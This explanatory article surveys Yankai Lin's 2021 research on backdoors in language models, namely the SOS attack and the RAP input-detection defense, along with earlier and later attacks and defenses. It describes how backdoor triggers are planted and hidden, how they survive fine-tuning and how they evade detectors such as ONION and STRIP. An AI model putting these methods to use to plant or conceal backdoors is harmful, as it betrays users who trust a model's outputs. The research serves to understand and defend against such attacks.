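# Yankai Lin's Research on Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Language Models

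## Backdoors in language models before the 2021 papers

A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, an attacker could train a spam filter to sort ordinary mail as well as any other filter but label any message containing a certain odd word "not spam". A spammer who knows the word could then get any message into the inbox. The label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, here "not spam", is called the target label.

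Yankai Lin, who works on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), co-wrote two papers on this threat in 2021, while at WeChat AI, part of the Chinese company Tencent. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* examines how well such backdoors stay hidden, and *RAP* proposes a way to catch inputs that contain a trigger. Lin's co-authors on both were Peng Li and Jie Zhou, also at WeChat AI, and Wenkai Yang (first author) and Xu Sun (corresponding author) at Peking University. Both papers respond closely to a few earlier attacks and defenses.

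### The threat model

Training a neural network from scratch takes more computing power than most people have, so they pay someone to do it or download an existing model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the risks of this in *BadNets*, and later researchers credit them with introducing the backdoor attack. In their scenario, a user does not fully trust the trainer, so she tests the finished model on examples she has kept back and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a set level. A malicious trainer therefore needs a model that passes this test but misbehaves on inputs containing a trigger. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so the user's examples almost certainly lack it and the test does not reveal the backdoor.

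The RAP paper assumes the same setting. A user adopts a model from an untrusted third party and either deploys it directly or first fine-tunes it, training it a little further on her own clean data. The attacker controls the training data, the model's parameters and the whole training procedure. The user has a small set of clean examples and knows nothing about the trigger. Some earlier work assumes a weaker attacker who can only slip a few altered examples into someone else's training data.

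To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a weakness to a model and chooses in advance what will trigger it. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a small change to an input that fools a model trained without tampering by exploiting a weakness it already has.

Gu and colleagues added a trigger to some of the training images, changed the labels on those images, and trained the network on the mixture. Such altered training examples are called poisoned samples, as are test inputs that contain the trigger. In their first experiment, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. The network's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while it gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the digits with the pixel. They then tested American traffic signs, where a sticker made the model classify over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they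 stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They also tested whether a backdoor could survive retraining. They retrained the last layers of the American sign model on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, so the backdoor still had an effect, though a much weaker one. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1% only after the researchers made the neurons that respond to the trigger twenty times stronger, which also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs.

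### From images to text

Two numbers were standard for judging attacks on text models by 2021. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly, and the attacker wants it to match that of an honest model. (Where one class is much more common than the other, papers often report an F1 score instead, which balances missed cases against false alarms.) The attack success rate, or ASR, measures the backdoor itself:

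ASR = (non-target inputs that the model assigns to the target label once the trigger is in them) ÷ (all non-target inputs)

The attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on non-target inputs because, if the target label is "positive", a positive review classified as positive is not evidence of a backdoor. Even a clean model has an ASR above zero because it makes ordinary mistakes. On one set of short movie reviews, a clean model had an ASR of about 9%.

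*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) used a whole sentence as the trigger. The attack targeted an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, trained to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. Dai and Chen inserted a bland remark about having watched the movie into some negative training reviews and relabeled them as positive. With 1% of the training data poisoned (100 reviews), the attack success rate (ASR) was 82% for a five-word sentence and 95% for a fifteen-word one. With 3% poisoned, it exceeded 99% for every length they tried. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about one point of the unpoisoned model's 84.5%. The attacker needed access only to a small part of the training data, not to the model.

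The other common trigger was a rare word, often a meaningless string such as "cf". Hardly anyone types such a string by accident, so the backdoor rarely goes off when the attacker doesn't want it to. But the string looks out of place, and *BadNL* (2020) criticized rare-word triggers because both people and machines can easily spot them. A neutral sentence can pass as part of a review, but it consists of common words that honest users also write, a problem that the first 2021 paper would measure.

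### Why fine-tuning did not settle the matter

By 2020 it was normal to download a large pre-trained language model, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune it for a particular task. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a backdoor in the downloaded model can survive fine-tuning on clean data. An attacker could therefore publish a poisoned copy of a popular model and reach even users who did their own fine-tuning.

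The attacker's problem is harder here than in the original BadNets setting, because the user's fine-tuning changes the weights after the attack. Kurita and colleagues wrote the goal as a search for weights θ that minimize L(FT(θ)), where FT is the user's fine-tuning and L measures how badly the backdoor works afterwards. They penalized solutions in which the backdoor and the user's task pull the weights in opposite directions, since fine-tuning would then undo the backdoor. They also changed the trigger's word embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model, replacing it with the average embedding of words already tied to the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews. A rare trigger also helps here, because it hardly ever occurs in the user's data and fine-tuning therefore barely changes its embedding.

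On movie reviews, the combined method reached an ASR (which Kurita and colleagues called "label flip rate") of 100% after fine-tuning, with clean accuracy within a point of a model without a backdoor. It did so even when the attacker had only reviews from a different source. In one such case, simple training on poisoned data reached an ASR of only 14.5%. The combined method's ASR was also 100% when the triggers were the names of five technology companies instead of gibberish.

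The attack was less effective in other experiments in the same paper. The spam filter was the hardest target. The method could flip only about 58% of spam messages while leaving normal performance intact, perhaps because spam contains so many other giveaways. When the user fine-tuned with larger steps and smaller batches of examples, the ASR on movie reviews dropped to between 50% and 63%, though accuracy also fell somewhat. These results show that fine-tuning can weaken the attack, although it does not guarantee safety.

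Kurita and colleagues also suggested checking for backdoors by inserting every word in the vocabulary, one at a time, into sample texts and looking for rare words that flip the label suspiciously often. They expected this check to fail against triggers made of several words, which the SOS attack in the first 2021 paper later used.

### Changing a single word's embedding

The attack closest to Lin's two papers came out in March 2021, without him. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, asked how little of a model an attacker needs to change. Wenkai Yang was again first author and Sun corresponding author. (The Li here is Lei Li, a different person from Peng Li.)

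Embedding Poisoning freezes the rest of the model and adjusts only the trigger word's embedding until texts containing that word receive the target label. In the version of BERT attacked, this changes 768 numbers out of roughly 110 million. The method appeals to attackers because the model never looks up the altered embedding when a text lacks the trigger word, so its output on that text is unchanged. Clean accuracy therefore stays the same, apart from the effect of the occasional test text that happens to contain the word.

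Freezing everything else also lets the attacker use text unrelated to the user's task. Earlier attackers retrained the whole model, so they needed data resembling that task to keep the model accurate on it. Yang and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia instead. On long movie reviews from IMDb, their attack had an ASR of 98.6%, and clean accuracy was 93.57%, compared with 93.58% before the attack. When they retrained the whole model on the same kind of unrelated text, the ASR was just as high, but clean accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than chance and which any user would have noticed.

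Embedding Poisoning also survived fine-tuning, with an ASR above 98% in all four combinations of datasets tested. An embedding tuned on very short texts worked less well in long ones, and in one such case the ASR fell to 73%, but tuning on longer texts fixed this. Both of the later 2021 papers reuse the method of editing only embeddings, SOS to attack and RAP to defend.

### Two early defenses

A user who receives a finished model cannot inspect its training data but can examine each input as it arrives, which is called an online defense. Two online defenses for text existed before Lin's papers, and RAP competes with both.

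The defense in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) was first developed for images and uses the fact that a good trigger works on any input. Gao, Xu and colleagues blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits and fed the blends to a backdoored model. The model's predictions varied, as they should. When the 8 carried the trigger, the model predicted 7, the attacker's target, every time. An input is therefore suspect if its predicted label stays the same however heavily the input is altered.

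For text, the defender makes a number of copies of the input and in each one replaces a share of the words, at random, with words from texts of another class. The model classifies every copy, and the defender computes the average entropy of the predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log yₙᵢ

Here N is the number of copies and yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for copy n. With two classes, a copy that the model rates 99% positive adds about 0.06 to the sum, and one that it rates fifty-fifty adds 0.69. A low average means that the model's predictions stayed confident across the altered copies, so the defender rejects the input. She sets the threshold by deciding what share of clean examples she is willing to reject by mistake. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), Gao's group reported that on text, STRIP missed 1.1% of poisoned inputs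 on average when it wrongly rejected 3% of clean ones.

When STRIP is applied to text, replacing words can delete the trigger, a problem that does not arise in the same way with blended pictures. Yang and colleagues pointed out in the RAP paper that the earlier tests assumed several trigger words in each text, so that one would probably survive. If the attacker inserts only one and the defender replaces 40% of the words, the trigger disappears from about 40% of the copies and the poisoned input starts to look clean. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best share of words to replace also ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the dataset and the attack, and a defender has no easy way to know it beforehand. STRIP is also slow, because with the 20 copies they settled on, every input needs 21 predictions.

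ONION takes a different route and tries to remove the trigger before the model sees it. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model; a higher number means less natural text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compute the perplexity p₀ of the full sentence. They then deleted each word in turn and computed the perplexity pᵢ of what was left. The suspicion score of word i is

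fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A stray "cf" makes a sentence much less natural, so deleting it sharply lowers the perplexity, and the word gets a high score. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION cut the ASR by 56 percentage points on average and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. In one experiment with rare-word triggers in short movie reviews, it removed the trigger from 690 of 912 poisoned reviews, and the ASR on those fell to 18%. The attack succeeded on all of the other 222, where the trigger remained. ONION also removed some words that were not triggers, mostly rare ones, with little effect on the results. The drawback is again computing time, since a 200-word review needs 201 perplexity calculations.

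Qi and colleagues first posted ONION in November 2020. They described it as the first defense that could help both users who train their own model on a poisoned dataset and users who receive a model with the backdoor already in it. It generally did less well against sentence triggers than against rare words. On the short movie reviews, with BERT as the victim model, ONION lowered the ASR from 100% to 38% for rare words, but only from 100% to about 76% for a trigger sentence. It did better against trigger sentences on news articles. Sentence triggers are harder to remove because each word of a fluent sentence fits its neighbors, so deleting one word at a time does not make the text more natural. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) later noted that triggers consisting of a grammatical pattern, with no inserted text, escape for a similar reason.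 A sentence therefore looked like the safer choice for an attacker in early 2021, provided that nobody set it off by accident.

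## August 2021: measuring how well a backdoor stays hidden

In August 2021, Yang and colleagues presented *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, the earlier of the two papers Lin co-wrote that year. They argued that clean accuracy and ASR don't measure whether anyone would notice the attack. The company that runs the model might spot a rare trigger word, and its users might set off a trigger sentence by accident, so even an attack with an ASR near 100% might not stay secret for long.

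### Why rare words are easy to find

ONION had already shown that deleting a stray word makes a text look more natural to a language model. Yang and colleagues tried to prove why. They used a bigram model, a simple language model that predicts each word only from the word before it. For a text T with m words, the perplexity is the product of all these word-to-word probabilities, raised to the power −1/m. If T̂ is the text after the word wⱼ has gone, their theorem is

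PPL(T̂) ≤ C × [TF(wⱼ) ÷ p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁)]^(1/(m−1)) × PPL(T)^(m/(m−1))

TF(wⱼ) is the word's share of all the words in the model's training text. The term p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) is the probability of finding the word's two neighbors side by side. C depends on the size of the training text and is almost exactly 1.

In the proof, deleting wⱼ replaces two factors in the product with one. The old factors are the probability of wⱼ after its left neighbor and the probability of the right neighbor after wⱼ. The new factor is the probability of the right neighbor after the left one. No word pair containing wⱼ can be more common than wⱼ itself, so if wⱼ is very rare and its neighbors often appear together, the new factor is much larger than the two old ones multiplied together. The deletion then makes the text more probable and lowers its perplexity.

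With C taken as 1, the formula guarantees that deleting wⱼ lowers the perplexity whenever p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) is larger than TF(wⱼ) × PPL(T). For example, a text might have a perplexity of 50 and contain a nonsense string, found once in a hundred million words, between two words that occur as a pair once in ten thousand. The condition then holds easily, and deleting the string from a 20-word text must lower the perplexity by at least 24%. In a 230-word review, the guaranteed fall is only about 2%.

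Yang and colleagues also drew two plausible conclusions that rest on intuition and experiment, not on the theorem. The first was that common words also stand out when inserted at random. For a word that makes up a thousandth of all text, the two words on either side of it would have to account for a twentieth of all word pairs before the formula guaranteed anything, and no pair is that common. The second was that deleting an ordinary word changes the perplexity little or even raises it, which the theorem cannot show because it gives only an upper limit.

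The experiment used IMDB movie reviews, with GPT-2 replacing the bigram model. Yang and colleagues deleted each word in turn and ranked the resulting perplexities. Deleting the rare trigger word always gave a perplexity in the lowest tenth. The words of a trigger sentence did not stand out in this way.

They turned this check into a measure, the detection success rate (DSR). The check flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity, and the DSR is the share of poisoned texts in which the trigger is among the flagged words. Unlike ONION, the check needs no tuned threshold. It would be a crude defense, since it flags about 23 words in an average IMDB review whether or not there is a trigger. The DSR ignores these false alarms, so it measures how well a trigger blends in rather than how useful the check would be in practice.

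### How ordinary users set off a sentence trigger

For IMDB, the trigger sentence was about watching the movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. When Yang and colleagues inserted it into negative reviews, the backdoored model labeled 95.97% of them positive. They then tried parts of the sentence. Mentioning only watching the movie with friends was enough in 94.41% of cases, watching it last weekend in 92.65%, and watching it at a nearby cinema in 39.59%. People often write such things in honest reviews, so they could trigger the backdoor by accident. If the system kept labeling their negative reviews positive, someone would eventually notice the problem.

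The false triggered rate (FTR) puts a number on this. For a fragment S of the trigger T,

FTR(S) = (non-target inputs that the model assigns to the target label once S is in them) ÷ (all non-target inputs)

and FTR(T) is the average of FTR(S) over the fragments that people would really write. In practice, Yang and colleagues chose five fragments for each trigger sentence. They inserted the fragments into every non-target text instead of looking for texts that already contained them, because a test set may hold very few of those and each fragment would then face different texts. The five IMDB fragments averaged 63.85%.

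Yang and colleagues examined the model's attention to find out why fragments of the trigger sentence can activate the backdoor. In BERT, each word draws on the other words in the text, with weights that add up to 1. The classifier bases its decision on the last-layer state of a special marker that BERT puts at the start of every text. In a clean model, inserting the trigger sentence barely changed which words the marker drew on. In the backdoored model, almost all of the weight went to the trigger sentence, and a fragment of it still received a large share. Yang and colleagues proposed that the backdoor may activate once enough trigger words are present, but attention maps alone cannot establish that the weights cause the wrong label.

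### SOS: responding only to the full combination

Their own attack, SOS (Stealthy BackdOor Attack with Stable Activation), uses several ordinary words as the trigger and is meant to activate only when all of them appear. During training, texts with all the words get the target label. Training also includes texts that lack one of the words but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore an incomplete trigger. Yang and colleagues call this negative data augmentation. The incomplete examples must come from every class. If they were all negative reviews, for instance, the model could learn that an incomplete trigger means "negative", which would be a new backdoor.

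Like Embedding Poisoning, SOS changes only the embeddings of the trigger words. The aim was to make the model respond to these words wherever they appear, so that the attacker can put them into any natural sentence. On IMDB, the original sentence and three rewordings all had an ASR between 95.6% and 95.8%. Yang and colleagues credited Xinyang Zhang, Zheng Zhang and Ting Wang with a similar idea from 2020, but considered their own method simpler and usable with any number of words.

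They compared SOS using three trigger words with a rare-word attack and a sentence attack on five datasets. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Rare-word DSR | Sentence FTR | SOS DSR | SOS FTR | SOS ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 99.96 | 63.85 | 1.00 | 8.35 | 95.66 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 99.48 | 55.23 | 0.16 | 4.11 | 99.98 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.28 | 72.02 | 6.68 | 5.50 | 97.18 |
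| Twitter (abusive posts) | 69.60 | 88.00 | 0.09 | 8.89 | 99.97 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 70.36 | 99.23 | 1.92 | 10.27 | 98.50 |

The DSR of the sentence attack never exceeded 1.16%. Rare words were harder to detect on Twitter and Jigsaw, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the unusual swear words already in those texts. Clean accuracy (or F1 score) under SOS stayed within 0.05 points of the clean model's on every dataset. A version with four trigger words gave similar results, with FTRs between 4.05% and 10.85%.

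The attention maps for SOS differed from those of the sentence attack. When a review contained all three trigger words, the attention weight concentrated on just one of them, and Yang and colleagues compared the other two to catalysts. When any of the three was missing, the map looked like a clean model's.

SOS was less reliable when the user fine-tuned the model on other data. A backdoor planted with Amazon reviews kept an ASR of 94.23% after clean fine-tuning on IMDB, and one planted with Jigsaw comments kept 99.94% on Twitter. But the ASR of one planted with Yelp reviews fell to 40.21% after fine-tuning on IMDB, while the sentence attack still reached 96.01%. Yang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that a model memorizes a fixed sentence more firmly than a set of separate words, and that the Amazon backdoor survived better than the Yelp one because the Amazon data includes many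 more movie reviews.

### What the two measures leave out

Like the ASR, the FTR is above zero even for a clean model. On IMDB, a clean model labeled about 6% of the negative reviews positive after Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger sentence or a fragment of it. They reported the clean model's FTR for three of the five fragments, and it averages 6.46%. On the same three, SOS averages 8.12% and the sentence attack averages 75.55%. They published no clean-model figures for the other datasets, so it is unclear how much of the 10.27% on Jigsaw comes from the backdoor.

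The average also depends on which fragments the researchers pick. For the sentence attack on IMDB, the rates for individual fragments ranged from 12.31% to 94.41%. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with three, seven and nine fragments and got averages of 75.55%, 66.01% and 64.43%, so the average seems to settle from about five fragments onward. But it counts each fragment equally, no matter how often people write it.

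More seriously for SOS itself, the FTR never covers an honest review that happens to contain all three trigger words, because each of the five fragments lacks at least one of them. Such a review would presumably set off the backdoor about as often as the attacker's own sentences do. One could well occur, since the words are everyday nouns and the average IMDB review has about 230 words. Choosing more trigger words, or less common ones, would reduce the risk.

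The FTR also doesn't measure how often false alarms would occur in normal use, since it covers only cases where the user has already written the fragment. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures this more directly, using 5,000 general-purpose requests to three backdoored chat models. One-word triggers went off on 0.8% to 1.2% of the requests, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. These figures support the idea of requiring several words together.

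Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, adopted both the FTR and the incomplete examples. They wanted a backdoor that activates only when one word appears in the instruction and another appears in the text to be processed. Training on examples with just one of the words was not enough, because the backdoor still activated when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, so they had to add examples of that case too. A low FTR may therefore hold only for the kinds of near miss that the attacker thought of.

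The DSR has a different problem. Yang and colleagues counted detection differently for each attack. The check succeeded against SOS if it flagged any one of the trigger words, but against the sentence attack it had to flag more than half of the sentence. They did this because deleting one word disables SOS, while a long trigger sentence still works with one word missing. But the sentence attack's near-zero DSRs come partly from the stricter requirement, so the two columns of results are not directly comparable.

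The difference puts SOS at a disadvantage, which makes its low DSR more convincing. If the check flagged a tenth of the words at random, it would hit at least one of three trigger words about 27% of the time. On IMDB it did so only 1% of the time, so the trigger words blend in better than the average word does. But the check deletes single words, so it cannot reveal whether a whole sentence is out of place, which a person reading the review might notice.

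### Comparing the attack with a clean model

The clean-model baseline matters for the ASR as well. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argued that a high ASR does not prove that a backdoor is at work, since adding the trigger may confuse any model. They proposed the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = | ASR of the backdoored model − ASR of a clean model |

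Both models classify the same triggered texts. For rare words the correction is small, about 9 points for BERT on short movie reviews.

The correction is much larger for attacks that rewrite the whole text. When the trigger was a grammatical pattern, the clean model's ASR on the same reviews was 25.46% and the backdoored model's was 98.18%. When the trigger was a writing style, such as that of the Bible, the figures were 79.98% and 94.70%. On a hate-speech dataset, clean models already had ASRs of around 90% with style triggers, and backdoors added less than five points. Shen and colleagues explained that rewriting can produce strange text that no model handles well, and that it can change the meaning so that the "wrong" label is correct.

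SOS does well by this standard on IMDB, where its attack success rate is 95.66%, compared with 6.21% for a clean model given the same sentence. The criticism applies mainly to the style and grammar attacks that other researchers published in 2021.

Subtraction also has a drawback, because a high clean rate leaves little room for a difference. The Bible-style backdoor has an ASRD of only 14.72 points, but the clean model already misclassified 80% of the rewritten reviews. If the backdoored model misclassified those same reviews, the backdoor flipped nearly three-quarters of the rest. Reporting both rates is more informative than reporting only the difference.

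### From attention maps to defenses

Yang and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that defenders might spot poisoned inputs by their extremely abnormal attention patterns, since SOS makes the model concentrate on a single trigger word. They based this suggestion on a handful of attention maps.

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), Lyu, Zheng and colleagues examined the effect across many models. They looked for attention heads that normally focus on a particular word or punctuation mark but switch to the trigger when it appears. Among models trained on IMDB, 79% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones had at least one head that switched away from a strongly positive or negative word. For heads that normally focus on punctuation or BERT's special markers, the figures were 86% and 1%. Lyu and colleagues used this pattern to detect backdoored models,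 whereas the 2021 suggestion was to detect poisoned inputs.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) presents X-GRAAD, a defense that checks inputs. It scores each word by multiplying two quantities: how much more attention the word receives than the average word in the text, and its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the word's embedding would affect the model's decision. If the highest-scoring word in a text is above a limit set on clean data, X-GRAAD garbles one or two of its characters and runs the model again. The defender needs full access to the model's internals.

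On BERT, Das and colleagues reported an ASR of 0% for three word-based attacks on three datasets. This is lower than a clean model's rate, so they may not have counted in the usual way. Results were worse on some other models. On news articles, one attack on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, still had an ASR of 48.5% with their method, while ONION cut it to 3.9%.

Das and colleagues' test of multi-word triggers is the most relevant to SOS. They used three short, unusual phrases, and the model came to depend mainly on a single word in each, much as in the SOS attention map. X-GRAAD lowered the ASR from 83–100% to 1.2–5.8%. However, these backdoors were not trained on incomplete triggers, and the test did not include SOS itself, whose trigger words are common.

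Looking for one dominant word works less well when the trigger is a sentence or a grammatical pattern, because the attention spreads over many words. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore compared attention heads with each other in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference. Many heads that attend to different things on clean text attend to the same things on triggered text. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of heads in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on a scale where 1 means identical. With a grammatical trigger, the 99th percentile of similarity rose from 0.885 on clean inputs to 0.972 on triggered ones.

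Their defense picks out heads that are both unusually similar to others and important to the output, retrains them to behave more like the remaining heads, and then gently fine-tunes the model on clean examples. One of the attacks they tested, like SOS, requires several triggers to be present together. The defense lowered that attack's ASR from between 89% and 96% to between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and task, while clean accuracy fell by up to about five points.

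Other findings suggest attention is an unreliable signal on its own. When Huang and colleagues tested an earlier attention-based filter against their two-word attack on chat models, the ASR stayed above 95%. Models also concentrate attention on certain harmless words, and *Defusing the Trigger* (2026) warns that this concentration means little unless the defender considers the word's function. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model switch languages. The heads that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language, so removing them could also damage ordinary behavior.

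A 2026 replication found this kind of damage when its author disabled the heads most involved in a backdoor that made Llama 2 refuse requests with a fixed sentence. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes how the ASR seemed to drop from almost 100% to about 65%, but only because the model now often refused in slightly different words. When every refusal was counted, the rate was still about 99%, and the model's answers to ordinary requests had become worse.

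## Late 2021: detecting poisoned inputs by their robustness

Later in 2021, at the natural language processing conference EMNLP, Yang and colleagues presented robustness-aware perturbation (RAP), a defense that detects inputs containing a trigger. An attacker wants the trigger to work in any text, so the model has to keep giving the target label whatever else the text contains. RAP exploits this by adding a word that lowers the model's confidence on ordinary texts. If the confidence hardly changes, the text probably contains a trigger.

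### Why poisoned inputs are hard to disturb

Adding "It was terrible!" to a favorable review makes a sentiment classifier much less sure that the review is positive. But if a negative review contains a trigger that makes the classifier label it positive, the same addition makes almost no difference, because the attacker trained the classifier to ignore negative words around the trigger.

To test the limits of this effect, Yang and colleagues planted a rare-word backdoor in a model trained on Amazon reviews and put the trigger into artificial texts of 200 words each. The model labeled 99.84% of the texts made of Wikipedia sentences positive, and 99.56% of those made of random words. With Embedding Poisoning, which changes only the trigger word's embedding, both figures were above 99.9%. The paper gives no rates for the same texts without the trigger, so the model might have called some of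 them positive anyway, but the other words in the texts almost never overrode the trigger.

Yang and colleagues explained this by comparing backdoor training with adversarial training, a standard method for making models robust. In adversarial training, the model practices on the most damaging small change to each example. The two methods minimize

Adversarial training: E[L(f(x), y)] + λ E[max L(f(x + Δ), y)], over small changes Δ

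Backdoor training: E[L(f(x), y)] + λ E[L(f(t + x), y_T)]

Here E is an average over the training data, L is the loss (how wrong the model's output f is), t is the trigger and y_T is the target label. Yang and colleagues then replaced the last average with a maximum over all texts x. This makes backdoor training look like adversarial training on a single example, the trigger, with every text in the dataset treated as a change to it. These changes are far larger than those in normal adversarial training, so the model becomes extremely robust whenever the trigger is present.

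Replacing the average with the maximum is justified only if the attack is nearly perfect. A loss cannot be negative, so if the average is zero, the maximum is zero too. But the average can be small even when the trigger fails completely on a few texts. In the paper's IMDB tests, the attacks failed on almost 4% of negative reviews. The comparison therefore describes the attacker's goal better than it describes some real backdoors, and it suggests that RAP should have more trouble with weak backdoors.

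### How RAP checks an input

The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", and RAP checks only inputs the model gives that label. The defender then picks a rare word and adjusts only its embedding, so the model's predictions on ordinary inputs stay the same, as in Embedding Poisoning.

Let p(x) be the model's confidence that text x has the protected label, and let d = p(x) − p(w + x) be the fall in confidence when the defender puts the word w at the start. She adjusts the embedding to minimize

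L = average of { λ × max(0, c_low − d) + max(0, d − c_up) }

over clean texts with the protected label. In the main tests, c_low was 0.1, c_up was 0.3 and λ was 1. The loss is then zero if adding the word lowers the confidence by between 0.1 and 0.3 on every text. The upper limit matters because a word that could overturn any prediction might disturb poisoned texts as well. Yang and colleagues also tried to find an existing word with the right effect, but this was very hard and sometimes impossible.

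RAP relies on the backdoor, rather than a term in the loss, to keep the model's confidence steady on poisoned texts, because the defender has no such texts to train on.

She then measures d for her clean validation texts and chooses a threshold according to how many of them she is willing to reject. In an invented example, she has 1,000 clean reviews and is willing to reject 1% of them, so she sets the threshold at the tenth-smallest fall, which is 0.06. A new review whose confidence goes from 0.97 to 0.79 passes, because the fall is 0.18. One that goes from 0.99 to 0.98 falls by only 0.01, so she rejects it as poisoned. She would also reject an unusual clean review that went from 0.99 to 0.95.

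Two error rates measure how well this defense works. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the defense wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of poisoned inputs that it wrongly passes. Both rates include only inputs that the model gives the protected label. A defender can always lower the FAR by accepting a higher FRR, so defenses should be compared at the same FRR.

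### When a suitable word must exist

Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about when such a word exists. The theorem covers models with two labels and treats the added word as a small change to the numbers that represent the text. It assumes the model classifies every clean input correctly with some margin, and that the trigger works on every text that would not otherwise get the target label, including nonsense.

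Let s(δ) be the size of the smallest change that lowers the model's confidence by at least δ on every clean input with the protected label. The theorem states that if

2a × s(δ) ÷ b < δ

then the same change lowers the confidence by less than δ on every poisoned input. A threshold of δ would then separate clean and poisoned inputs without error. The value a is the model's highest confidence on any poisoned input minus ¼, so it is close to ¾ for a strong backdoor. The value b is a distance within which no clean input from the other class can cross over to the target label.

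The proof shows by contradiction that the confidence on poisoned inputs cannot fall steeply. If it fell steeply on some poisoned input, a change no larger than b would stop the trigger from working. But the underlying text would still belong to the other class after such a change, and the theorem assumes that the trigger works on all texts in that class.

The theorem does not guarantee that any real model satisfies the inequality, which is demanding. With a strong backdoor, the approximation used in the proof implies that the model must be at least about three times as sensitive to small changes on every clean input with the protected label as on the most sensitive clean input of the other class. Yang and colleagues argued that the inequality is easy to satisfy, because other researchers had found tiny changes that fool a model on almost any input, but they did not measure a, b or s(δ) for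 their own models. The theorem also does not show that adjusting one embedding will find the right change, so the case for RAP rests mainly on experiments.

### Results and cost

Yang and colleagues used the same five datasets as the SOS paper, with BERT as the model and one trigger in each poisoned text. Every attack had an ASR above 95%. They compared RAP with STRIP, which replaces words at random and flags texts whose predictions stay confident, and ONION, which deletes words that make a text look unnatural. They set each threshold on clean data so that the FRR on that data was about 1%. The table gives the FAR in percent.

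| Dataset | Sentence trigger: STRIP | ONION | RAP | Embedding Poisoning: STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 27.78 | 99.23 | 1.35 | 1.12 | 6.58 | 0.52 |
| Yelp | 31.02 | 99.53 | 0.07 | 48.01 | 3.62 | 0.02 |
| Amazon | 1.37 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 23.04 | 5.36 | 0.07 |
| Twitter | 29.85 | 93.58 | 0.03 | 87.89 | 55.90 | 0.18 |
| Jigsaw | 82.81 | 98.68 | 0.08 | 68.82 | 27.23 | 9.67 |

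Against backdoors planted by ordinary training with rare words as triggers, RAP's FAR never exceeded 0.20%, while STRIP's reached 72.84% and ONION's 52.20%. RAP's actual FRR on new clean texts was between 0.73% and 1.61%, so its low FARs did not come from rejecting many more clean texts than planned.

ONION did badly on abusive posts partly because swear words are rare enough that it deletes them too, and the classifier then classifies the posts as harmless. RAP leaves the original words in place. Yang and colleagues gave STRIP an advantage in the comparison by using the best share of words to replace for each dataset and attack.

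RAP's worst result in these tests was the 9.67% on Jigsaw. Allowing an FRR of 5% lowered it to 6.13%. STRIP did better than RAP in a few cases when the allowed FRR was higher. For example, on IMDB with Embedding Poisoning and a 5% FRR, STRIP missed 0.16% of poisoned reviews and RAP missed 0.46%.

The researchers also tested models that a user had fine-tuned on clean data after the attack. They expected the backdoor to be weaker, so they lowered the bounds c_low and c_up to 0.05 and 0.2. At a 1% FRR, RAP's FAR ranged from 0% to 8.86%. The highest rate came from Kurita and colleagues' weight-poisoning attack, when the backdoor was planted using Amazon reviews and the model was then fine-tuned on IMDB.

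RAP also takes much less computation to run. It needs two predictions per input, one with the added word and one without, compared with 21 for STRIP and roughly one calculation per word for ONION. RAP does require some training before deployment, but Yang and colleagues judged this to be little work, similar to choosing thresholds for the other two.

### What the defender needs

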